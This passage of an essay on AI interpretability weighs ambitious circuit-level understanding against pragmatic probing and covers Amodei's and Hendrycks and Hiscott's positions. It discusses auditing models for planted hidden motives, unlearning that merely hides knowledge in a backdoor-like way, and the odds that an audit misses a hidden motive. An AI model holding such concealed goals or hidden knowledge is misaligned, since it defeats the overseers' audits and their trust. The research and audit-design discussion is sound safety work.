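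One commenter objects that AI systems contain too much detail about the world for any person to hold in mind. Gao could answer that a person only needs to look up the detail relevant to a particular question. But to be sure of the answer, that person would have to know that nothing elsewhere in the network changes it, which again requires understanding all the detail. If a well-supported but uncertain answer is good enough, the commenter sees little difference between the ambitious approach and the pragmatic one. The commenter still wants people to pursue most of the ambitious projects, because those projects may produce new tools and are more likely to work on very different systems.

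Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a similarly demanding goal in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He expected extremely powerful AI within a few years and considered it unacceptable to deploy such systems without understanding them. He hoped for something like a brain scan that could reliably detect most of a model's problems, and set 2027 as Anthropic's target. This goal requires wide coverage more than a description of every weight, but an NLA that finds one planted motive in about one attempt in eight is still far from reliable. The urgency he describes can equally support the pragmatic side, because if powerful systems arrive before complete understanding does, people will have to rely on partial methods.

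### The case against reverse-engineering

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the attempt to explain neural networks by building up from neurons and circuits. They consider networks complex systems, like the weather or a society, whose behaviour people can't usefully reduce to a few mechanisms. An explanation short enough for a person to understand, they argue, would have to leave out most of what a very large model contains. They also say that years of effort have produced few practical results, and recommend studying high-level representations instead.

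Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about compression has some experimental support. In the network that finds the largest of four numbers, shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, even though researchers understood the network very well. But the argument is strongest against trying to understand a whole model at once. Physicians can often explain one disease in detail without being able to describe every molecule in the body. Researchers have also used explanations of single mechanisms to make correct predictions about language models, so some parts of a complex network can be read. Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative still involves looking inside models, and the Sonnet 4.5 case is a good example of what it can achieve.

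### Which purposes need circuits?

Detecting a known pattern usually doesn't require a circuit. If a company has good examples of harmful requests, a probe can detect similar ones without explaining how the model processes them, though the company has to keep testing the probe on requests disguised in new ways. Finding the cause of past behaviour often doesn't require a circuit either, as long as there is independent evidence to check, such as the mistranslated training data.

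Detail matters more when two mechanisms produce the same behaviour. Companies sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and afterwards it fails questions on the subject. The training may have removed the knowledge or only hidden it, in which case someone could recover it. Shone and Dunlap compared models' neurons before and after training to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge, in some cases through something like a backdoor. Detecting this required looking inside the models, but not tracing a complete circuit.

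Predicting how a model will behave in new situations often requires knowing its algorithm. The weight-sparse model that counts brackets averages a signal over the whole text, so researchers could predict that it would fail on long lists. A probe could have found the signal without revealing the averaging. When a situation is easy to reproduce, testing the model directly is simpler and more reliable. Knowing the algorithm is most valuable for situations that nobody can stage safely or realistically, including those in which an AI system would have a real opportunity to do serious harm. Even then, researchers have to know what could override the algorithm, as learned priors can override look-ahead in the chess network.

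Ruling out a mechanism is the hardest task. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and their audit has a 12% chance of detecting the motive if it exists and no chance of a false alarm. If they find nothing, the probability falls only to 8.9%. Finding nothing in ten such audits would lower it to 3%, but only if each audit had an independent chance of detecting the motive, which is unlikely when they all use the same tools on the same layer.

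To do much better, researchers would need to account for nearly everything that contributes to the behaviour. Most published circuits don't meet this standard, including the one for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small.
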